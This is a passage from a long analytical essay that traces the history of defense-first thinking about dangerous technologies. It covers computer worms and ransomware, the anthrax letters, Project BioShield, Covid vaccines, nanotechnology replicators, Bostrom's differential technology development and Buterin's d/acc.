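By then, ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, had become profitable for criminals. US financial institutions must report suspicious payments to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit. Their ransomware filings rose from 487 in 2020 to 1,489 in 2021, and the 2021 filings were worth nearly $1.2 billion (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). Orrick's *FinCEN reports ransomware payments exceeded $2.1B from 2022 to 2024* (2025) puts the total at about $2.4 billion for the nine years to 2021 and nearly as much for the next three. FinCEN (2025) counted 267 ransomware variants in the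 reports for 2022 to 2024.

Ransom payments understate the harm because they leave out repairs and lost work. But many ransomware gangs break into each victim's network themselves instead of releasing a worm, so their success is evidence that computers are badly defended in general, more than evidence about self-replication.

### Damage as a share of the benefits

The best official figures for checking Kurzweil's percentage are from 2016. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) put that year's damage at $57 billion to $109 billion, or 0.31 to 0.58 percent of US GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2018) estimated that primarily digital goods and services made up 6.5 percent of GDP in 2016. Damage was therefore roughly 5 to 9 percent of digital output, at least 48 times Kurzweil's ceiling.

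This comparison is too harsh on Kurzweil. The damage figure includes stolen trade secrets, data theft by employees and attacks that flood a website with traffic, most of which involve no self-copying program. Digital output also omits much of the benefit of computers, such as the time people save with a free search engine. Even if computing brought benefits equal to all of US GDP, the damage from all malicious activity would still exceed Kurzweil's ceiling by a factor of three to six. The damage from self-copying programs alone would fall below the ceiling if it made up less than about a sixth of the total on the high estimate, or a third on the low one, which is quite possible.

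Nobody can settle the matter with the available data. The Council of Economic Advisers warned that companies hide breaches for fear of hurting their share price, so even its wide range may be too low. The UK government (2025) published a similar figure for Britain, £14.7 billion a year or 0.5 percent of GDP. Kurzweil's later, vaguer phrase, "a small fraction", is consistent with all of this, but no good evidence supports his original percentage.

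He was right that viruses would not destroy the networks they spread through. US digital output grew from $505.3 billion in 1997 to $1,351.3 billion in 2017, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Measuring the Digital Economy* (2019).

### The anthrax letters and Project BioShield

In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Anthrax bacteria multiply inside a victim but do not normally spread from person to person, so doctors could manage the outbreak with antibiotics. A contagious pathogen would have been a much harder test of medical defenses.

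The FBI concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefense laboratory and killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, someone inside the defensive program misused its materials, which is a different risk from the malfunctioning shields Joy had worried about.

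Congress responded with the Project BioShield Act of 2004. Companies had little reason to develop treatments for diseases that hardly anyone catches, so the government promised to buy suitable products for a national stockpile. Crooks and Liars (2006), quoting the Washington Post, gives the program's size as $5.6 billion, which is well under $1 billion a year over its ten years. Kurzweil had told Congress to spend tens of billions a year, though BioShield was only one part of US biodefense.

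The first contract went to VaxGen, a small California company that was to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million. VaxGen had never brought a drug or vaccine to market, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO report on anthrax vaccine production does not instill confidence*. The government canceled the contract in December 2006 after the company missed a milestone, according to GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007). The contract accounted for more than a third of the roughly $2.33 billion in awards listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*.

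The government had promised to pay for a finished product, which left a small company with the risk of developing it. Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract* reports that the government had by then also begun to fund research directly. Meanwhile, the older anthrax vaccine was expiring in storage. CIDRAP's *GAO critiques anthrax vaccine procurement, management* reports GAO's warning that this could waste $100 million a year.

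BioShield produced useful stocks, including a safer smallpox vaccine that also protects against mpox, a related disease. But when mpox reached the United States in May 2022, the stockpile held only about 2,400 usable doses, the New York Times reported that August. The government had bought some 20 million doses earlier but let them expire.

### Kurzweil and Joy on the 1918 flu

Biologists soon confirmed the warnings about what laboratories would be able to do. In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook University in New York announced that they had built working poliovirus from mail-order DNA. In October 2005 government and university scientists reported that they had reconstructed the influenza virus of 1918, which had killed perhaps 50 million people. They put its full genome in GenBank, a public database.

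In a statement dated October 9 in KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005), Kurzweil called this "extremely dangerous" and demanded the genome's removal. Eight days later he and Joy published an article in the New York Times. In the passages Boing Boing (2005) reproduced, they called the genome essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They argued that making the virus from the data would be easier than building an atomic bomb from its plans, because the virus requires no plutonium or enriched uranium, and that the virus could kill many more people than a bomb.

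They suggested publishing the scientific findings without the complete genome, which approved researchers could still obtain under security conditions. They wanted scientific organizations to reach international agreements limiting such publications. They also called for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defenses against natural and artificial viruses. The Foresight Institute quoted this call approvingly, under a headline that presented it as a protest against a "risky" recipe.

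Both men had changed their positions. Joy was now asking for a shield, though in 2000 he had said that genetic engineering was too powerful to be shielded against in time. Kurzweil's earlier examples of fine-grained relinquishment had been machine designs, but now he wanted to restrict a piece of knowledge, and restricting knowledge had been the most controversial part of Joy's original proposal. They had disagreed about how much to give up, but when they considered a particular genome, they could agree on a narrow restriction and a large defensive program.

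The agreement does not show that the restriction would have worked. The genome was already public and stayed public. A US advisory board on biosecurity had reviewed the research and supported publication because other scientists could use the data to study dangerous flu strains and prepare for them. Kurzweil himself had warned that bans deprive responsible researchers of tools they need. Sharing the genome with approved researchers reduces that problem, but somebody has to decide whom to approve. The Manhattan Project is also an odd model for anyone who distrusts central power, as Buterin does, because it was a secret government program that produced a weapon.

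The convergence also did not settle the argument over nanotechnology or AI, because it concerned a virus that existed, had already killed millions and could be fought with familiar kinds of medicine.

### Covid-19

No biological Manhattan Project was under way when Covid-19 appeared, but years of research on related coronaviruses and on messenger RNA vaccines had done some of the preparatory work. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce a harmless piece of the virus, which trains the immune system. Designers can adapt one to a new virus by changing the instructions. The US military's research agency had funded early work on the method by the biotechnology company Moderna.

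Chinese researchers released the virus's genome on January 11, 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on their vaccine's design two days later. Deployment took far longer:

| Step | Date | Days after design |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna's vaccine designed | January 13, 2020 | 0 |
| First volunteer injected | March 16, 2020 | 63 |
| Large trial begins | July 27, 2020 | 196 |
| US regulators authorize it | December 18, 2020 | 340 |
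| Half the world's people have had a dose of some Covid vaccine | about early November 2021 | about 660 |

Kurzweil had mostly blamed regulation for the slowness of medicine, but US regulators took only 18 days to authorize Moderna's vaccine after the company applied. Most of the time before that went into testing whether the vaccine was safe and effective, by injecting about 30,000 volunteers, half with a placebo, and waiting for enough of them to catch Covid-19. Different rules could shorten the testing, for instance by letting researchers infect volunteers deliberately, but the evidence would be necessary under any rules.

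A lag of 340 days is far too long to stop an uncontrolled epidemic. Early outbreaks of Covid doubled about every three days. At that rate, an infection would in theory spread from one person to everyone on Earth in 33 doublings, or about 100 days. In practice, growth slows as the virus runs out of people to infect, and governments and individuals slowed it further by reducing contact. This allowed more time for the vaccine to arrive, but at enormous expense.

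The World Health Organization counted about 1.8 million confirmed COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020, when vaccination had barely begun, and estimated that the true number was at least 3 million. It later estimated 14.9 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, over 2020 and 2021. About 10 million of them came in 2021, when effective vaccines existed but most people could not yet get one. In January 2021 the organization's director-general said that richer countries had given more than 39 million doses, while one of the poorest had given just 25 doses. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

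Kurzweil had predicted a "vastly more intense" response to replicators that could kill on a large scale. He was right about what happened after Covid arrived, when governments closed schools and borders and paid for vaccine factories before they knew whether the vaccines would work. But they had not prepared on anything like that scale beforehand, and his argument depended on such preparation, at least for a pathogen that spreads quickly.

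### Why nobody tested the nanotechnology defenses

In 2000, Joy thought it quite likely that assemblers, general-purpose machines that build things molecule by molecule, would arrive within 20 years. Kurzweil was more cautious, guessing that they would take at least one decade and probably more than two. Nobody has built an assembler, let alone one that can copy itself from materials found in nature.

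Such a machine would have to gather raw materials and energy, make all its own parts, assemble them with very few mistakes, and carry or receive the instructions for doing so. Engineers can do versions of some of these tasks separately. For example, a scanning microscope can push single atoms into place on a surface, but that is far from building a working machine.

Scientists disagreed about whether the rest was possible. In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley argued that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to control all the atoms in a reaction, and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that his designs did not use such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already build molecules precisely. Living cells prove that molecular machines can replicate, but not that engineers can build hard, dry ones that do. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2006 that nobody could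 reliably predict how well Drexler's proposed systems would eventually work, and recommended experiments. Governments and companies mostly spent their nanotechnology money on new materials, electronics and medicine instead.

Manufacturers also had little commercial reason to build a replicator that could survive in the wild. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix argued that a compact factory could make molecular products without any free-roaming replicators. Someone would have to deliberately build a dangerous one. The Foresight Institute's rule against replication in nature therefore forbade something no legitimate manufacturer needed.

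The closest thing to the self-replicating machines Joy feared was made of living cells. In 2021, researchers in Vermont and Massachusetts reported that small clusters of frog cells could sweep loose cells into piles, which then grew into new clusters. The process worked only in a dish stocked with frog cells, and it stopped after a few generations.

No laboratory came close enough to building a replicator to need the Foresight Institute's guidelines or Merkle's Broadcast Architecture, so neither can be credited with the absence of gray goo. The planetary immune system that Freitas and Kurzweil debated would have had nothing to detect. Someone who worried about nanotechnology in 2000 could reasonably worry less by 2022, but only because replicators had proved harder to build than expected.

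### What the record supports

The results are easier to judge when the defenses that failed are kept apart from those that nobody tried:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Forecasts that failed | Joy's expectation of assemblers by about 2020; the hope that people responding to each new computer virus could keep up with the fastest ones |
| Defenses that worked late | Patches for Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry; Covid vaccines |
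| Defenses never built | VaxGen's 75 million doses; the biological "Manhattan Project"; a nanotechnological immune system |
| Claims never tested | That the Broadcast Architecture would contain nanomachines; that society could stop a deliberately released engineered plague |

Kurzweil's defenders can make a good case from this record. Researchers took two days to design a vaccine against a virus that had been unknown a few weeks earlier. Modelers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million Covid deaths in their first year of use. The long delay came in testing, manufacturing and distribution, which money and planning can speed up. The vaccines depended on genetic engineering, so a broad ban on that field in 2000 would probably have prevented them. This is strong evidence against such a ban, though Joy may never have wanted one so broad.

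Computer security also improved. In 2004 Microsoft began turning on the Windows firewall by default, which protected people who had never thought about worms. Automatic updates shortened the delay before many others installed security fixes. Worms still caused serious damage in 2017, but the internet survived them all and remained very useful. Defending and learning from mistakes worked fairly well against threats that left time to recover.

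The case is much weaker for an attack that society might not recover from. The record from 2001 to 2022 points to these weaknesses in the older position:

- Deployment lag was often longer than the time needed to invent the defense. Kurzweil and More wrote far more about developing protections than about getting them to people.
- Governments and companies built many defenses only after an attack or outbreak. BioShield followed the anthrax letters, and the default firewall followed several worms.
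- The people who could provide protection often had too little reason to do so. An owner who leaves a computer unpatched endangers other people's machines, and a vaccine for a rare disease has few buyers.
- Defenses decayed when nobody maintained or checked them, as the expired smallpox vaccine and the ignored patching alerts show.
- Defensive institutions could supply attackers. The leaked National Security Agency tools did so, and the Army's laboratory did too if the FBI was right about Ivins.
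- Success against mild threats was poor evidence about severe ones. Slammer outran every human response, and the damage stayed limited largely because its author had not told it to destroy anything.

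## From choosing what to build first to d/acc, 2002 to 2023

Kurzweil and More argued that defenses could hold up against dangerous technologies, but they said little about what people should build first. That choice matters because, from 2001 to 2022, good patches and vaccines often existed but reached most people too late. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that safety depends partly on the order in which technologies arrive. Buterin built d/acc on this idea 21 years later.

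### Bostrom's argument about order

Bostrom surveyed ways humanity could die out or permanently ruin its prospects. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of such a disaster below 25 percent. He ranked the sudden disasters roughly by probability and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first.

He agreed with Joy that nanotechnology favored attack. A destructive nanorobot seemed considerably easier to develop than a global immune system against it, so he expected a "period of vulnerability" before the defense was ready. He was not confident about biology either. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones.

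But Bostrom agreed with Kurzweil about broad bans. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that some people would violate any ban. A few violations of a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals do little harm, but even one could be fatal if it released nanorobots that replicate in the wild.

He argued that people can still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which one comes first. His policy, "differential technological development", which later writers shortened to differential technology development, was to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He wanted defenses against nanotechnology in place before many independent groups could attack with it. In biology, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, drugs, protective gear, sensors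 and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible. Most of that list reappears in Buterin's 2023 essay.

Kurzweil also wanted strong defenses, but he valued faster progress in general and thought defenses might safely lag briefly behind. Under Bostrom's policy, faster progress improves security only if it helps defenders more than attackers. He treated a development that helps both equally as neutral, unless it came from "countries we identify as responsible" and so increased their lead over potential enemies. This exception is dangerous because almost every government considers itself responsible.

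Bostrom also imagined a case in which one laboratory had built an assembler, others were close behind, and dangerous replicators were much easier to design than defenses. Nations would then have to restrict and monitor assemblers until the defenses were ready. If a country refused to join and persuasion failed, he thought the others might have to attack it. Differential technology development therefore began with a powerful central enforcer as a last resort, the part Buterin most wanted to avoid.

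Bostrom and Buterin also disagree about when superintelligence should arrive relative to other technologies. In 2002 Bostrom wanted it early, despite its dangers, because it could advise on policy and shorten the wait for defenses against nanotechnology. Kurzweil gave strong AI a similar role in 2005. Buterin treats superintelligence as one of the main things people need time to prepare for.

### Why speeding up everything helps so little

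A simple example shows how much the order can matter. Its numbers are invented and only illustrative. Suppose that a threat arrives in year *T*, that someone invents the defense in year *I*, and that the deployment lag is *L* years. The number of years people are exposed is

*E = I + L − T*

or zero if the defense is in place before the threat arrives. If every exposed year carries the same risk *r* of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

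*P = 1 − (1 − r)ᴱ*

If the threat arrives in year 10 and the defense arrives in year 12 but takes three years to deploy, people are exposed for five years. At a risk of 3 percent a year, the chance of disaster over those five years is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 percent. The table compares this case with four ways of changing the pace of research.

| Change | Threat arrives | Defense invented | Defense deployed | Years exposed | Chance of disaster |
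|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 12 | Year 15 | 5 | 14% |
| All research twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 9 | 4 | 11% |
| All research half as fast | Year 20 | Year 24 | Year 27 | 7 | 19% |
| Only the defense invented 5 years sooner | Year 10 | Year 7 | Year 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Only the threat delayed by 5 years | Year 15 | Year 12 | Year 15 | 0 | 0% |

Doubling the speed of all research halves the two years between the inventions but doesn't shorten the three years of deployment. Even infinitely fast research would leave those three years and a risk of about 9 percent. Cutting deployment from three years to one would reduce the risk just as much, without speeding up any research.

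Slowing everything down lengthens the exposure but also postpones it by ten years, which people could use to prepare. Delaying only the threat works as well as hurrying only the defense. Joy wanted to give up dangerous technologies and keep the rest, so his proposal resembles the last row more than the third row. If selective delay is possible, the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer defense to restraint, and the case for defense must rest on other grounds, such as how hard it is to make rivals accept a delay and how many benefits people would lose because of it.

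The example favors defense by assuming that researchers can finish their work three years before the threat exists. Kurzweil admitted in 2005 that people did not yet know enough about nanotechnology to design specific defenses. General defenses such as air filters partly avoid this problem because they also work against airborne germs that nobody has seen before. The example also keeps the yearly risk fixed, although faster research might raise it by giving more people the means to cause harm.

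### What if there is no defense?

Putting the defense first helps only if someone can invent one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered what might happen if no one could. He compared human creativity to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

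His main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asked what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but the expelled physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Sooner or later, people would have destroyed many cities for money, for revenge or just to see what would happen.

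Bostrom then stated the hypothesis in general terms. If technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has left its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require global cooperation.
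- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

He used "devastation" to mean something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting more than a decade.

A period of vulnerability ends when protection becomes reasonably affordable. If protection is impossible and people keep the dangerous technology, the vulnerability is permanent. In the example above, *I* is then infinite, so no choice about what to build first can help.

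This led Bostrom to argue that, to be able to deal with black balls in general, civilization would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases before anyone invented the dangerous technology. He illustrated this with a "freedom tag", a wearable device that would continuously upload video and audio for machines to interpret. He thought narrower measures could give partial protection against particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of everyone being free to buy a machine that makes it.

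Bostrom said that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis was false, but he did not say that it was true. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what a general capacity to stabilize civilization would require. In a discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an EA Forum critique of the surveillance conclusion, the critic accepted that Bostrom was giving a reason for surveillance, not a final verdict.

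That defense is fair, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is whether people should build a system that lets a government watch everyone all the time. Such a government could also ruin humanity's prospects, and it might be impossible to remove. The answer depends on how the risk of a black ball compares with the risk of permanent tyranny, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

### The Oxford paper of 2022

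For many years, people discussed differential technology development mostly within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) presented it to a wider audience in *Differential technology development*, as a principle for governments, companies and philanthropists who fund or regulate research.

Sandbrink and colleagues took climate policy as their precedent. Governments had promoted low-emission technologies partly to reduce the harm from older ones, and the group proposed doing the same in fields such as synthetic biology and AI. Technologies can reduce each other's risks, and the group's principle is to take advantage of this "by affecting their relative timing". They also found that the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. In the example above, a defense that arrives in year 15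 still protects everyone from then on.

Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's coauthors, developed the argument in a book chapter. In *Differential Technology Development*, he described three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies modify a dangerous technology so that it does less harm, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. Defensive technologies protect people from the dangerous technology, and substitutes reduce the need for it.

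Sandberg also examined past attempts to restrict technologies. None of the bans he considered was completely effective, but they tended to work when the technology needed large, visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when one authority could decide and enforce. A 1995 international protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and most countries banned human reproductive cloning, for which there was very little demand. Bans tended to fail when people had strong reasons to want the technology and could develop it cheaply and out of sight, as with recreational drugs and file sharing.

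These findings support Kurzweil's doubts about broad bans but weaken his claim that forbidden work would carry on underground. Sandberg found that bans affect research and business more than the technologies themselves, because most researchers work openly and depend on funding and prestige. The long prohibition of recreational drugs, for example, drastically reduced scientific research on them while production continued. Bans are therefore much better at slowing new discoveries than at removing existing technologies.

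Sandberg's most vivid example of a better order is inventing vaccines before long sea voyages. He saw no strong reason why vaccines had to come later, and thought that having them first would have prevented the massive epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. This is too optimistic, because someone would still have had to bring the vaccines and distribute them, and protecting the people of the Americas was often not a priority for the Europeans who arrived.

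### Buterin's quarrel with the accelerationists

Andreessen published his manifesto in October 2023, when effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that favors faster technological progress in general, was gaining followers. Buterin began his reply a month later by agreeing with much of the case for faster progress. He thought that delaying technology by even a decade would do enormous harm, and that US drug regulators were far too willing to hold up treatments that could save lives.

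He disagreed about direction because he thought people who simply maximize profit will build too much of some technologies and too little of others, including those that protect people from harm. He pointed to environmental problems that people had solved or begun to solve. Solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate had led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to pay for the research. The ozone layer is recovering because governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol. He argued that newer technology often fixes the problems of older technology, but only when people deliberately make it do so.

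The ozone example also supports fine-grained relinquishment, which Buterin says less about. The Montreal Protocol restricted specific chemicals, and national governments had to enforce it. Better technology helped by providing substitutes, but they were not enough on their own.

Buterin was also uneasy about the movement's enthusiasm for weapons. He argued that to favor military technology in general, people have to believe that the strongest military power will reliably be on the right side, now and in the future. American military technology was easy to approve of in 2023 because Ukraine was using it to defend itself. But in a 2024 interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that someone might start working on weapons because of Ukraine and a year later face a completely different war in Gaza.

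### How easy defense might protect freedom

Kurzweil wanted defenses because they would save lives. Buterin does too, but he also believes that places that are easy to defend tend to have freer governments. Mountainous Switzerland, for example, gives much power to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, whose peoples, according to the anthropologist James C. Scott, lived for centuries outside the control of any state. On the open Eurasian steppes, by contrast, little stood in an invader's way, and people had to conquer others or be conquered themselves.

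A community that can easily protect itself does not need a powerful ruler for protection. If attack is easy, everyone has reason to fear everyone else, and Buterin expects a period of general conflict to end in rule by the strongest.

He applies the same reasoning to modern problems. Governments have less reason to invade people's privacy in search of hackers if computers are secure, and less reason to restrict people who might spread a disease if vaccines arrive quickly. Good defenses therefore reduce how often a society has to decide whom to punish.

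Buterin had learned how hard such decisions are for a group without leaders. He advised Gitcoin Grants, which distributes money to public projects using a formula that favors those with many small donors. After a dispute about some of the recipients, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding as well as to increase it. Many participants hated the idea. He concluded that communities find it much easier to reward good things together than to punish bad ones, which is why even democratic organizations often leave punishment to a central board.

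The historical argument is suggestive, but a few chosen cases cannot establish a general rule. Buterin has cited the British Empire to show that protection by the sea encourages openness and democracy, yet people in its colonies experienced little of either. A country that is safe from invasion can use its security to invade others. Japan, also an island state, built a brutal empire in the 1930s.

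Medieval castles are an even better counterexample, because they made defense easy and helped local lords dominate everyone nearby. Buterin acknowledged this in 2025, when he wrote that he wanted defense like Switzerland's, not like feudal lords' castles. So it matters who owns the defenses as well as how well they work, which is why he insists on decentralization as a separate condition.

### Why protectors are a risk

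Buterin complained in 2023 that too many plans to save the world rely on giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping that they use it wisely. His example was OpenAI's board, whose five or so members had just tried to dismiss the company's chief executive without properly explaining why.

He had also asked people on social media whether they would prefer one group to have a ten-year monopoly on advanced AI, or everyone to wait ten years for it. He varied the group between polls, including companies, governments and international bodies. In all nine polls, most people preferred to wait. This evidence has an obvious weakness. As the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to government money, so they could be expected to dislike central control.

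In 2025 Buterin made the stronger claim that the center is often the source of the risk, using Covid as his example. Several governments had funded research that made viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and he thought this might have caused the pandemic. The World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus spread through the air. Compulsory distancing and vaccination caused a political backlash that he thought could last for decades.

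The origin of the virus is still disputed, so his first example proves little. The leaked National Security Agency tools used in the 2017 attacks better support his general point, as do the anthrax letters if the FBI was right about who sent them.

But during Covid, governments paid for vaccine factories on a scale that no volunteer network could have matched. Central institutions can create dangers, but they can also provide defenses that nobody else will pay for. The evidence supports limiting and checking their power more clearly than it supports doing without them.

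### Atoms, bits and the three parts of d/acc

Buterin divided defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits, and each of these in two. The world of atoms has a large scale and a small scale. The large scale includes conventional defense, but he thought its most neglected part was resilient infrastructure, such as local power and food supplies. He thought this mattered because broken supply chains would probably kill more people in a nuclear war than the explosions and radiation. The small scale means biology now and "later nanotech". He mentions nanotechnology only in passing, though it was the danger that most worried Joy and Bostrom around 2000.

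Buterin divided the world of bits by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers cases where they readily agree, such as the theft of digital money. Info defense covers deception and manipulation, where they may not. The distinction affects who can provide the protection, because a program can block an intruder on its own, but deciding what is misleading takes the judgment of many people, and whoever decides gains power over everyone else. Buterin admitted that he was stretching the word "defense" to include some info defense tools, because they mainly help well-meaning people reach agreement.

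In 2025 Buterin explained d/acc by asking what happens when one of its parts is missing. Without "defensive", the result is e/acc with more widely shared technology. This may prevent one group from seizing control at the start, but if attack remains easy, people face a constant risk of catastrophe, and also the risk that someone will offer to protect them and then stay in charge permanently.

Without the "decentralized" part of d/acc, people accept central control for the sake of safety. Buterin quoted Bostrom's description of the freedom tag as an extreme case of such control, and objected that the protector may be dangerous too.

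Without "acceleration", people try to stay safe by slowing technology down. Buterin thought this would sacrifice huge benefits and be unstable, because whoever cheated most successfully would get ahead. He accepted that restraint can work in some cases, such as limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but did not think it could work forever.

Kurzweil's program comes close to d/acc, but it isn't decentralized because it includes regulators and police surveillance. Bostrom had introduced the idea of putting defenses first, but his 2019 conclusion goes much further toward central control than Kurzweil's program.

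### Can people tell defense from attack?

Differential technology development requires people to know which technologies favor defense. Nielsen doubted that they could, because most technologies can be used for both attack and defense. Many countries describe their nuclear weapons as defensive. Calling a technology defensive whenever it saves lives does not help much, because a group that owns a vaccine can let its enemies die by withholding it, yet this does not make the vaccine a weapon.

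Buterin compared "defense" with "freedom", another idea that is useful even though its borderline cases are hard to define. He accepted that a technology might favor different sides at different times. The comparison is reasonable, but it does not help someone decide whether to fund a particular project.

A better answer is that nobody has to classify every technology as offensive or defensive. People choosing between projects only need to ask how much each one would help an attacker compared with a defender, given what both already have. An air filter would give a terrorist almost no help. A program that finds flaws in software is much harder to judge, because it helps whoever uses it first. It does not belong permanently in either category, since its effect on safety may depend on whether the people who maintain the software get it a few months before everyone else.

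This answer works better for speeding technologies up than for slowing them down. Funders can choose the clear cases, such as air filters, and leave the doubtful ones alone. A regulator who wants to slow dangerous technologies has to judge the doubtful cases too, because they include much of biology and AI, where a mistake could let a weapon through or block a cure.

Vague categories are also easy to exploit. Buterin had some sympathy with the worry that accelerationists would build whatever they liked and call it defensive. By 2025 some people were using the name d/acc while describing their focus as "OFFENSE".

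Nielsen's main objection would remain even if everyone could sort technologies perfectly. He thought d/acc made good sense if the world is fundamentally safe. But there may be what he called "recipes for ruin", devastating technologies that anyone could easily make once they knew how. If so, Nielsen thought the only sensible protection was probably to avoid learning them, and d/acc includes no method for doing that. Joy had likewise wanted limits on certain kinds of knowledge in 2000. Buterin is betting that most dangers have a defense and that people can find it in time. That may be a good bet for pathogens, but nothing guarantees it in general.

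### What Buterin inherited

The table compares the two positions and gives the most likely source of each idea they share. "Through Bostrom" means the idea reached Buterin through the literature on differential technology development.

| Subject | Defense-first position, 2000 to 2005 | d/acc, 2023 to 2025 | Likely route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main remedy | Build defenses instead of giving up whole fields | Build technologies that favor defense | Through Bostrom |
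| Order | Keep defenses ahead, or a quick step behind | Speed up protection relative to attack | Through Bostrom |
| Narrow limits | Forgo specific designs, such as machines that carry their own replication codes | Discourage technologies that favor attack | Through Bostrom |
| Why broad restraint fails | Careless and malicious people carry on | Whoever cheats gets ahead | Unclear; possibly independent |
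| Political freedom | Enforcing a broad ban would take a totalitarian state | Easy defense helps free government survive | Probably independent |
| People and AI | Merge with the machines | Merge gradually, starting with better tools | Borrowed, but from an unnamed source |
| Who defends | Regulators, scientists and police surveillance | Individuals and communities using open tools | Not shared |
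| Technical control | Central computer or secure server | No central choke points, except a proposed brake on AI chips | Not shared, apart from the exception |

There is no evidence that Buterin borrowed any of this directly from the people who answered Joy. His 2023 essay does not mention Kurzweil, Joy or Drexler. In it, Buterin explains how d/acc fits eight existing outlooks, from e/acc and libertarianism to public health, but does not include More's transhumanism among them. In 2025 he placed d/acc in a liberal tradition that includes John Stuart Mill, Stewart Brand and Buckminster Fuller, and again named nobody from the 2000 dispute.

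People can absorb an idea without remembering where it came from, so this silence is not conclusive. But Buterin names many other influences, including novelists, historians and economists, and had no obvious reason to hide this one.

The evidence for an indirect route is much better. Buterin calls d/acc a "re-branding" of differential technology development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He recommends a 2022 explanation by Oxford researchers, a description that matches the paper by Sandbrink and colleagues. They credited Bostrom when they announced the paper in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*. Bostrom had cited Joy's essay, Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, Freitas's work on gray goo and the Foresight Institute's guidelines. He also thanked Freitas for comments and Joy for discussions.

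Kurzweil is only weakly connected to this line of ideas. Bostrom cited Kurzweil's 1999 book in a list of works on superintelligence, but not Kurzweil's reply to Joy or his program of defenses. Of the participants in the earlier debate, Bostrom drew mainly on Joy and the nanotechnology researchers. Nielsen (2024) traces the term "differential technological development" to Bostrom's 2002 paper but notes that the concept is older. Drexler's shield against replicators is one early version.

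The chain also helps explain why Buterin might not have known about the dispute. The Oxford researchers credited Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* rather than his 2002 paper. Someone who followed their reference would find a book about AI, in which the dispute over nanotechnology is only background.

The Foresight Institute wrote the guidelines and hosted the gathering in April 2001 where Bostrom presented the first version of his argument. In the institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom invited comments on the longer version and wondered whether it could become a white paper for the institute. The institute was still active when Buterin wrote his essays, but neither essay mentions it, so its known influence on d/acc came through Bostrom.

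The economist Robin Hanson links the two periods. He commented on Bostrom's paper in 2002 and later discussed the urn of inventions in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. In 2023 Buterin listed him among those who had responded to Andreessen. In November 2024 Hanson and Buterin appeared with the economist Eli Dourado on the *d/acc closing panel* (2024) at Devcon, a conference for Ethereum developers. The panel took place a year after Buterin had proposed d/acc, so it is not evidence of where the idea came from. When Buterin discussed Hanson's work with 80,000 Hours, he talked about the evolution of intelligence and a future of uploaded minds, not about defense.

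Of Buterin's ideas, the hope of merging with machines is the most likely to have come from Kurzweil. Buterin said that this path was "far from original to me" but did not say whose it was. Kurzweil and More had both proposed it more than twenty years earlier, and many others had repeated it since, so Buterin could have heard it from almost anyone interested in the future of AI.

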